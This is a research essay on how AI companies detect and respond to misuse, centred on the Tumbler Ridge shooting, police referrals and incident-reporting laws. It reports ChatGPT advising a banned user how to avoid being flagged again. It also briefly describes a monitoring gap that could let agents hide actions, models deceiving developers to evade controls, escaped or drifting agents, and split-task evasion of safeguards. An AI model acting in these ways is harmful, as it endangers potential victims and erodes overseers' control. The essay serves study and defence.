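In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use." This wording leaves out misuse by customers, so the first phase probably can't show how much of that misuse OpenAI misses. Later phases might, since according to ITPro, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its "safety controls" under a White House accord, and misuse monitoring could reasonably count as a safety control.

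Critics say the assessors have too little access even for their current tasks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. An assessor of misuse monitoring would especially need to talk to investigators, because they know which leads they dropped for lack of time.

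Zvi notes that Anthropic has also pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. This could make misuse monitoring easier to examine, but only if that monitoring is part of the evaluators' assignment.

An earlier exercise at OpenAI showed that outsiders can find serious gaps in monitoring. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined how the company monitored its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.

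Some secrecy would be reasonable in a review of misuse monitoring, because a detailed account of a gap could help attackers exploit it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. After such a delay, an assessor could still publish how many tests the monitoring failed.

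Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine a company's procedures as well as its models, including whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. For misuse, an assessor would need to check whether monitoring covers cloud partners, resellers and accounts with zero data retention, because a company with an excellent classifier on its own website could still miss much of what happens elsewhere.

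Assessors could also measure a miss rate directly by planting test accounts. With the company's permission, the assessors would use these accounts to imitate known patterns of misuse against fake targets. The company's investigators would not know which accounts were tests. If they caught 28 of 40 within a set time, the miss rate would be 30%. Nobody would have to read a real customer's conversations. The result would apply only to the patterns the assessors imitated, and it might understate the miss rate if real attackers were more careful than the assessors.

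## What happens after misuse is detected?

A company that detects misuse can block the request, ban the account, warn victims, tell other companies, refer the user to the authorities or publish what it found. It often has to choose before it knows what the user intends. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had been writing about gun violence, and decided not to tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

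### What each response can achieve

| Response | What it can achieve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | Withholds help immediately, before anyone is hurt | Honest users get refusals, and a hostile one can reword the request or try another model |
| Ban the account | Ends the user's access | The company loses sight of the user, who may open another account |
| Warn victims | Lets them shut out an intruder or get to safety | The company has to work out who they are, and a mistaken warning causes alarm |
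| Tell other companies | Helps them find the same actor on their own services | An innocent customer may lose access to several services at once |
| Refer to the authorities | Brings in people who can search a home, seize weapons or make an arrest | An innocent user may face a police visit or detention |
| Publish | Helps defenders recognize the method | The actor learns what investigators know |

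OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. A ban is usually enough to stop a spammer, who needs the account to produce spam. But someone planning a shooting can carry it out without ChatGPT. Banning them removes a source of advice but doesn't alert anyone who could intervene.

Companies can also reverse a correct decision. A San Francisco woman is suing OpenAI over a former partner who stalked her. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports her claim that OpenAI's tools flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons" and that the company restored his access after a human review. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025 and says the company promised to investigate but never followed up. By January 2026 he was under arrest, charged with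 communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

OpenAI has since added steps between a ban and a call to the police. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with someone who seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account, and it plans to tell the parents if the user is a teenager. A parent who is told can lock up a gun or find a therapist without involving the police. But the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with ChatGPT, their parents often got an alert late or not at all.

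### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. She had described gun violence over several days, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed what she had written. *Mother Jones* later reported that she had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall.

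The employees disagreed about what to do. Mint reports that some saw a sign of possible real-world violence and wanted to alert the police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account.

Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that an internal safety team at OpenAI recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it. They also claim that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

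Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. On that account, ChatGPT advised her how to avoid being flagged again, according to *Mother Jones* reporting cited in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI found the account only after her name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. The attack injured at least 25 other people. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police, as WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports.

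British Columbia, which is among those suing, asserts in its complaint that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Local police already knew that Van Rootselaar was unstable. They had gone to her home after she started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026).

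A referral would probably have improved the chances of stopping her, though nobody can say by how much. It would have given the police eight months to look into her access to guns, and officers who remembered the fire might have taken a warning about gun violence more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers, who had only the chats. But the police had already dealt with her once without preventing the attack, and OpenAI has told the court that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

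### What OpenAI changed

On February 26, 2026, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Under the newer protocol, OpenAI looks for an "imminent and credible risk," and it can refer a user even if they haven't discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

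The word "imminent" appears in both versions, although it hardly describes an attack eight months away. If OpenAI would now refer the same account, it must be reading the word more loosely or giving more weight to general signs of danger. An outsider can't tell which from the published criteria, and so could not use them to predict a decision.

If the criteria changed before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned, including Van Rootselaar's. O'Leary placed the work on the criteria "several months" before the letter, but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked for a review of everything the company had flagged in the past year. By September OpenAI had reviewed past cases, according to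 a statement from Solomon's office reported in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

OpenAI now refers far more people to law enforcement. It used to make about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint, but it made more than 200 between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That pace would yield over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. The looser criteria probably explain much of the rise, though better detection and more users could also have contributed.

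OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots. It has not said how many led to arrests or turned out to be mistakes. It has promised to publish a community safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

Less is public about Anthropic's practice. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two police referrals within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for either.

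### The argument over a lower threshold

People who want more referrals to police stress how much AI companies already know about their users. British Columbia argues that OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's name, email address and approximate location. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The policy therefore left OpenAI free to call the police.

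Some of OpenAI's own investigators wanted a lower threshold too. At a meeting in summer 2025, staff from several departments reviewed about 10 cases to settle the criteria, and the investigators pushed for far more referrals. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing the murder of his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and photos of himself with a gun. Mint reports that employees know of no violence by him since. This doesn't show that OpenAI was right not to report him, because most people who write such things never attack anyone, and the few who will may write much the same.

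In a Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. In May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked that the woman was safe and then arrested the man, who had also been harassing her directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the referral brought the police to a woman in danger.

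Opponents worry about the other users whose chats a company would have to examine. The law professor Michael Geist argues that a duty to report private conversations would encourage more corporate surveillance, and that low standards could expose users to police investigations "or worse." In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he also warns that the duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. At the summer meeting, OpenAI's legal team argued for more user privacy. Mint reports that the company also raised the distress to a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced.

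A report to law enforcement can have much worse consequences than an unpleasant visit. After OpenAI passed information to the FBI, Brazilian authorities arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt. The arrest may have saved the boy's life, but it's also possible that the man was held for nearly two months over chatbot messages he didn't mean seriously.

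Fear of the police could also deter people from seeking help. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in the case of suicide. *Helping people when they need it most*, its earlier public statement of the rules, explained that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The same post said that OpenAI might report threats against other people, and Al-Sibai described an angry public reaction. After reading the post, someone who wants to be rid of violent thoughts might reasonably keep quiet about them. It is hard to measure how many people do this, because there are no conversations to count.

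The two sides would need to know how many of the users in question would go on to attack someone, and what a police visit would mean for the rest. Suppose that 1,000 users write something worrying that falls just below the threshold, and that two of them will later attack someone. If the police visit all 1,000 and stop one of the two, they prevent one attack and visit 998 people who would never have hurt anyone. That might be justified if each visit is a short talk with the family, but not if each one means weeks in custody. If 50 of the 1,000 were future attackers, the case for visiting would be much stronger. OpenAI could help replace these invented numbers with real ones by following up on what the police found after its referrals since the change and publishing the totals.

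The two sides are closer on openness. Geist wants companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and to publish annual totals of what they report to the police. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, expects that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but objects that the public cannot check a threshold that a company keeps private. The drawback of publishing the threshold is that a careful attacker could keep their messages just below it.

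### The lawsuits and Canada's proposed law

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting from survivors, victims' relatives, the province and the local school district. That month it asked a federal court in California to dismiss them all, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to warn the police (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026).

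Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, California has required psychotherapists to act when a patient seriously threatens someone. In response to lawsuits over a shooting in Canada, OpenAI said that it is not a therapist and that the standard does not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the court disagrees, companies will probably report many more users, because failing to report a user could make them liable for an attack, while a mistaken report would usually harm them less.

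On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations, with limited redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Once the court unseals the logs on December 8, outsiders should be able to compare what the reviewers saw in June 2025 with the threshold OpenAI says it applied.

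OpenAI has also asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner requiring the company to produce documents about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Canada's federal government has proposed Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful output, including encouragement of violence, and to direct users in certain crises to human help. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules, and companies would have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. The bill would probably cover general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps, according to Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*

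These duties mostly concern what a chatbot tells the user, whereas British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. In September Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough.

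### Sharing with other companies and governments

Companies often pass leads directly to each other, as OpenAI did with Anthropic in the Kenyan case, and Microsoft has promised since 2024 to notify other providers. The Frontier Model Forum is a more formal channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists the Forum among the company's industry partners, along with the Tech Coalition, which works on child safety. OpenAI's government partners include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

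The Forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Methods for getting past a model's safeguards fit that focus well, but romance scams and teenagers fascinated by shootings don't, so a user whom one company bans for violence may start again with another. The agreement also doesn't bind companies outside the Forum, including the Chinese developers of many leading open-weight models.

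The Forum does not appear to publish how many warnings its members exchange or how long they take. Referrals to governments give some idea of speed. The Florida man began writing about his breakup in March 2026, and the sheriff's office received his messages in May. The Brazilian case went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice before the police could act. Neither case shows how much of the delay was OpenAI's, but each extra agency adds time, and the warning could arrive too late if an attack is imminent. At the Canadian ministers' request, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, and by September 2026 it was dealing directly with the RCMP's cybercrime centre.

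The police may also receive only the user's side of a conversation. In Florida they got the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains of the same omission. The replies could show that a chatbot had proposed a violent role-play or encouraged a plan, which an officer would need to know to judge how serious the user was.

Governments can also request data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The company requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). But the police usually ask about people they already suspect, so these requests can't replace companies voluntarily reporting misuse.

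### Must companies report what their investigators find?

AI companies don't have to report most misuse. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which US law requires online services to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The material is illegal in itself, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do next.

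The newer AI laws have incident rules of their own, but they cover much rarer events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
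- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The developer has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

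New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers mostly the same kinds of incidents but gives developers only 72 hours to report them. Even if both laws had been in force in June 2025, neither would have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account. The shooting would not have qualified either, because it fell below the threshold of 50 people and did not involve stolen weights or a model out of control. Based on the published facts, the GTG-1002 campaign would also fall outside both laws, since people approved the main steps and nobody has reported deaths or damage on that scale.

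The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar. Its safety chapter, for developers of the most capable models, covers serious incidents in which a model was directly or indirectly involved. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
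| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

Reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires these developers to report serious incidents. A single death can count as a serious incident, so a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge could qualify if it happened in Europe and the chatbot's replies had contributed to it. A campaign like GTG-1002 could also qualify if it seriously breached European organizations.

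Even the European rules apply only once serious harm has occurred. They would usually not require a company to report that it had banned a fraud ring before the ring found a victim, or a user who had only written about an attack.

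## Does threat intelligence fill the gap between the other two functions?

Even if an AI company reviews its product carefully and tests its model thoroughly, a customer may still use them to hurt people. The Chinese studio that filled its dating apps with AI profiles is an example. A product reviewer might well have approved what looked like an ordinary companion app, and catastrophic-risk testers have no reason to measure whether a model can flirt.

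The gap between responsible-AI review and catastrophic-risk testing consists of cases in which a user does real harm, but the product has no fault of the kind reviewers look for and the user needs no model capability that testers would call catastrophic. Some of these cases are hard to foresee. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests before release cover failures someone has anticipated, while real use brings unexpected purposes and attacks.

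### Which team could notice which harm

| Harm | Product reviewers | Capability testers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool that favors one group | Before launch, by comparing results across groups | Not their job | Not their job |
| Phishing emails | Can foresee the risk, but not the sender | Before release, as a modest ability | While the actor is writing, if something links the account to an attacker |
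| Extortion after a break-in | Can foresee the risk, but not the attacker | Before release, if they test the hacking skills involved | Often only after the first victims |
| A covert propaganda campaign | Can foresee the risk, but not the campaign | Partly, since tests for manipulation are still immature | While the operators are drafting, or once posts are public |
| Work on a dangerous pathogen | Unlikely | Before release, as an ability | When a classifier blocks a request or someone examines the account |
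| A single mass-casualty attack | Unlikely | Before release, if the model could give significant help | During planning, or too late |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Before publication, as a general risk | Before publication, while the developer can still withhold the model | Only through victims, attackers' servers and other outside evidence |
| A model that acts harmfully unprompted | Before launch, as unreliable behavior | Before release, in tests for loss of control | Only if they watch models as well as users |

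The gap is clearest for phishing, extortion and propaganda. A tester can show that a model writes persuasive emails, but nearly every general-purpose model does, so that result is no reason to withhold a model. The harm depends on who sends the emails and who receives them, and an investigator may be able to find that out.

Investigators' methods work less well when a model causes harm unprompted. Anthropic looked for cybersecurity incidents involving its own models by searching roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from tests, training and agents' logs, for signs that a model had reached the internet. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts in which the company later found a fourth incident. The work resembled an investigation, but there was no hostile customer to identify. Banning a customer whose agent goes wrong by itself may also punish the victim.

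*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes adapting threat intelligence to this problem. Investigators would build a shared database of traces that AI agents tend to leave, such as typical domain names and preferred service providers. Such a database could help identify an agent's activity, but it would not by itself show whether a person had ordered it. The paper also recommends looking for agents that drift from their purpose during authorized work, as well as agents that have escaped.

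There are three plausible views of what threat intelligence contributes. It may fill the gap, because only investigators learn what hostile users do. It may simply run the safeguards that companies already have. Or it may be a poor substitute for testing, because investigators usually see harm only after it has started.

### Observed use as separate evidence

The best argument that threat intelligence fills the gap comes from Goldstein and Sastry, whose PPOu framework is a way to judge how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. Its name stands for the stages of the assessment:

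1. Plausibility: can the system do this at all? Experts try to make it succeed once, usually before release.
2. Performance: how well does it do it? Researchers use benchmarks, experiments and cost estimates to compare the system with other tools an attacker could use.
3. Observed use: do people actually use it this way? The evidence comes from company monitoring, journalism, public sources and incident databases.

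Each stage leaves a question that the next one can help answer. A model that produces a phishing email once may be too unreliable or expensive for criminals to use. Even if it can do so cheaply every time, criminals who already have good templates may not be interested.

Goldstein and Sastry use the example of terrorists and chemical weapons. Before release, testers might worry that a terrorist group would ask a model for new toxic compounds. Investigators might then find that terrorists use the model to choose a time and place for an attack, and that the people asking about chemistry work for a state with little expertise. They might also find a single chemistry request, or requests from dozens of groups. A chemistry test could reveal none of this, and each finding would call for a different response.

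Experts have wrongly predicted how a technology would be misused before. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing.

Missing cases make any count of misuse unreliable, and observed use has other limits too. An actor who ignored one model may adopt its successor, so the absence of misuse today is weak evidence about next year's model. Learning from misuse after release also raises an ethical problem, because the people who might be harmed usually have no say in whether the company releases the model. Goldstein and Sastry therefore advise policymakers not to rely on any single stage. Their framework deals mainly with people who misuse AI, so it is less useful for models that act harmfully unprompted.

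The framework is a strong argument that observed use is a distinct kind of evidence, but a weaker argument for the teams that now collect it, since they could be looking in the wrong places. Still, a company without investigators would have to guess the answer to the third question or wait for journalists and victims to supply it.

### An arm of the existing safeguards?

A skeptic could accept all this and still argue that threat intelligence isn't a separate function. AI companies already had usage rules, classifiers and account bans. Investigators handle the cases that software can't decide and suggest new patterns for it to catch, so they may be the people who operate those safeguards.

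Official guidance partly supports this view. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that both the EU's code of practice and a risk management profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology require monitoring after release as part of risk analysis. Both documents treat monitoring as a stage in one continuous process. The companies often describe the work similarly. Google, for instance, says it disables hostile actors' accounts and uses what it learns to strengthen its protections.

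The description leaves out cases in which a company's own safeguards played no part. Google found criminals planning to use a zero-day exploit but did not believe they had used Gemini, so a team that only operated Gemini's safeguards would have had no reason to get involved. In 2024, Microsoft promised to warn other AI providers about attackers on their services, where Microsoft can't ban anyone or adjust a classifier. Anthropic passed information about the Yemeni missile program to partners who could act against it outside Claude.

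The skeptic is right about much of the daily work, especially at a company that mostly investigates its own accounts. But unlike a classifier or an account ban, an investigator can also produce knowledge that is useful to people with no connection to the model.

### From cases to classifiers and tests

Investigators' findings are most valuable to the other functions when they change what a company blocks or tests. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic made several such changes after studying 832 banned accounts. The company expanded its detectors to catch techniques associated with the most worrying accounts, and started developing signals for detecting agents that carry out several stages of an attack on their own. Its most capable models now block requests for ransomware or mass data theft in real time. A verification program for security professionals handles requests that could help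 either an attacker or a defender.

These are real changes, but Anthropic does not appear to have published a before-and-after comparison showing how many more attackers it now catches.

Another of Anthropic's cases suggests how an investigation could expose a weak test. An Iranian actor used free accounts to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the actor split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A test containing only openly malicious requests would have shown a refusal rate of about 90% and missed this weakness.

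Google DeepMind has described the clearest route from observed misuse to new tests. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They proceeded as follows:

1. They used these attempts and records of past break-ins to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware.
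2. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost an attacker the most time, skill or money.
3. They selected 50 challenges to measure whether a model could make those stages easier.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% on challenges that involved staying hidden, but only about 6% on those that involved exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests paid too much attention to exploiting flaws and too little to reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a network.

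A company that tested only exploitation might therefore have underestimated how useful the model was to an intruder. But tests built this way also miss what the investigators missed. If Google's records contained few attempts by careful spies, the 50 challenges might not include what those spies need.

Anthropic made a similar connection for weapons. In September 2026, it published new evaluations, described in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), on the same day as its investigators' cases. It chose to test work on attack drones partly because its investigators had found people using AI models for such work.

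In one evaluation, a model had to write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. The drone had a forward camera, motion sensors and a barometer, but no GPS. Each trial allowed 12 launches, and after each launch the model received the flight data and could revise its code.

| Target | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 15% |
| Visible vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
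| All nine settings together (540 launches) | 20% | 1.6% |

No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, moving evasively or surrounded by decoys. Anthropic acknowledges that a simulation can't replace tests on real hardware. It uses the investigators' cases to establish that the threat is real, and the simulations to show how quickly models are improving.

The two kinds of evidence also cover different models. Anthropic's investigators can't monitor private copies of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, but its testers can measure how much help the model would give.

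Companies may also learn from each other's findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It's hard to tell from this general statement which safeguards changed or by how much.

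### Has an investigation ever delayed a release?

There appears to be no public case of a threat intelligence investigation delaying or blocking a model's release. The best-known restrictions of 2026 had other causes.

In August OpenAI slowed the development and release of Astra after internal evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company saying it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities." Anthropic's Project Glasswing also came from concern about a model's capabilities. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic wanted to study its most capable model's hacking abilities and design safeguards before the wider public got access.

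The US government caused the most abrupt restriction in June, when it issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OODA Loop's *Assessing the Malicious Use of Advanced AI Models* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide because it did not want to sort customers by nationality.

Evidence of misuse affected the terms on which Anthropic released Fable 5. The company required customers' requests and answers to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who normally had zero data retention. Anthropic explained that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. It also cited "substantial evidence of attempted misuse," ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It did not connect the rule to a particular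 investigation, but this is probably the closest public example of observed misuse restricting a release.

The original rule lasted about three months. After business customers objected, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would store the data in cloud systems the customers control. Until that arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic says the new system will prevent hostile use just as well.

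Investigators may have influenced other releases in private. But under the public frameworks, release decisions depend mostly on what a model can do, and it's unclear how a finding about actual users would change them. Such a finding could be very relevant. The Yemeni group asked Claude to work out why its rocket had failed, so a new model that was much better at diagnosing such faults would give a known group the help it lacked. Testers who knew about the case would have a good reason to measure that ability before release.

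### Harms that allow no second chance

Testing is necessary even when investigators are excellent, because they can find misuse only after someone attempts it. For some harms, even one successful attempt would be unacceptable.

Suppose that ten fraud rings each plan to cheat 1,000 people, and investigators stop each ring with a probability of 90% before it finds a victim. On average, they protect 9,000 of the 10,000 people, and they can keep looking for any ring they missed. Now suppose that ten groups each plan a mass-casualty attack, with the same 90% chance of being stopped. The probability that at least one gets through is

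1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

This assumes that the groups act independently and that any group the investigators miss will succeed. Real attacks often fail, so the true risk would be lower. But a detection rate that works very well against fraud could still be disastrous here. If a company finds a dangerous ability by testing a model before release, it can withhold that ability from all ten groups at once. This matters even more for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall after publication.

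Testing provides this protection only if the tests are good. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticized reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on models released by 2025. The companies often declared a model safe without explaining which results would have changed their conclusion. They also tended to underestimate their models by withholding useful tools or allowing only one attempt. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, outside researchers raised the model's score from 5% to 100% by working harder to get the most from it.

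Goldstein and Sastry call the underlying difficulty the capability elicitation problem. When testers can't get a model to do something, the model may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. Actors with a strong motive and plenty of time may find them later.

If investigators discover an actor using a model to do something the testers thought it couldn't, the company learns that its rating was wrong. For fraud or phishing, it may learn this early enough to protect most potential victims. For a biological attack, it could learn too late, so it has to be more cautious when its test results are uncertain, as OpenAI was when it slowed Astra.

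### How companies organize the work

Microsoft and Google had teams tracking hackers long before they had frontier models, so their investigators can start with evidence from outside an AI service, such as a victim's network or a piece of malware. OpenAI and Anthropic built their investigations around their own users and depend more on partners to learn what happened to victims.

Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic misuse reports starting in March 2025, about a year after OpenAI's first. Both companies can still learn from older security teams, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) advises AI developers to draw on outside expertise, particularly from cybersecurity, where threat intelligence is more mature.

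Other large developers reveal much less about misuse of their models. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the safety frameworks and related policies of 11 companies:

- Amazon has a threat intelligence team that tracks advanced hacking groups, and security centers that operate around the clock.
- Meta's framework concentrates on assessments before release and does not mention monitoring users.
- xAI describes real-time monitoring, models that look for hostile users, and classifiers for requests about cyberterrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

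None of the three appears to publish regular case studies of how people misuse its models, but they may still have investigators. Meta clearly investigates some hostile activity, since it tipped off OpenAI about a suspected scam in Cambodia. The survey also found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, although Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed investigations of users. When a framework doesn't mention a practice, that is therefore only weak evidence that the company doesn't do it.

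The survey included no Chinese developers. The leading ones do not appear to publish comparable misuse reports, and they would have little record of how people use their open-weight models. Neither they nor xAI are on the list of members that the Frontier Model Forum's executive director gave lawmakers (Meserole, 2026), so xAI may not receive the warnings that members exchange.

### When one company makes the model and another hosts it

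Many businesses use Claude or OpenAI's models through a cloud company. The cloud company knows who pays for the account and may see what else the customer runs on its servers. The model's developer may recognize a method of misuse from earlier cases. Neither can easily do the other's part of an investigation. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organization can see every sign of harm.

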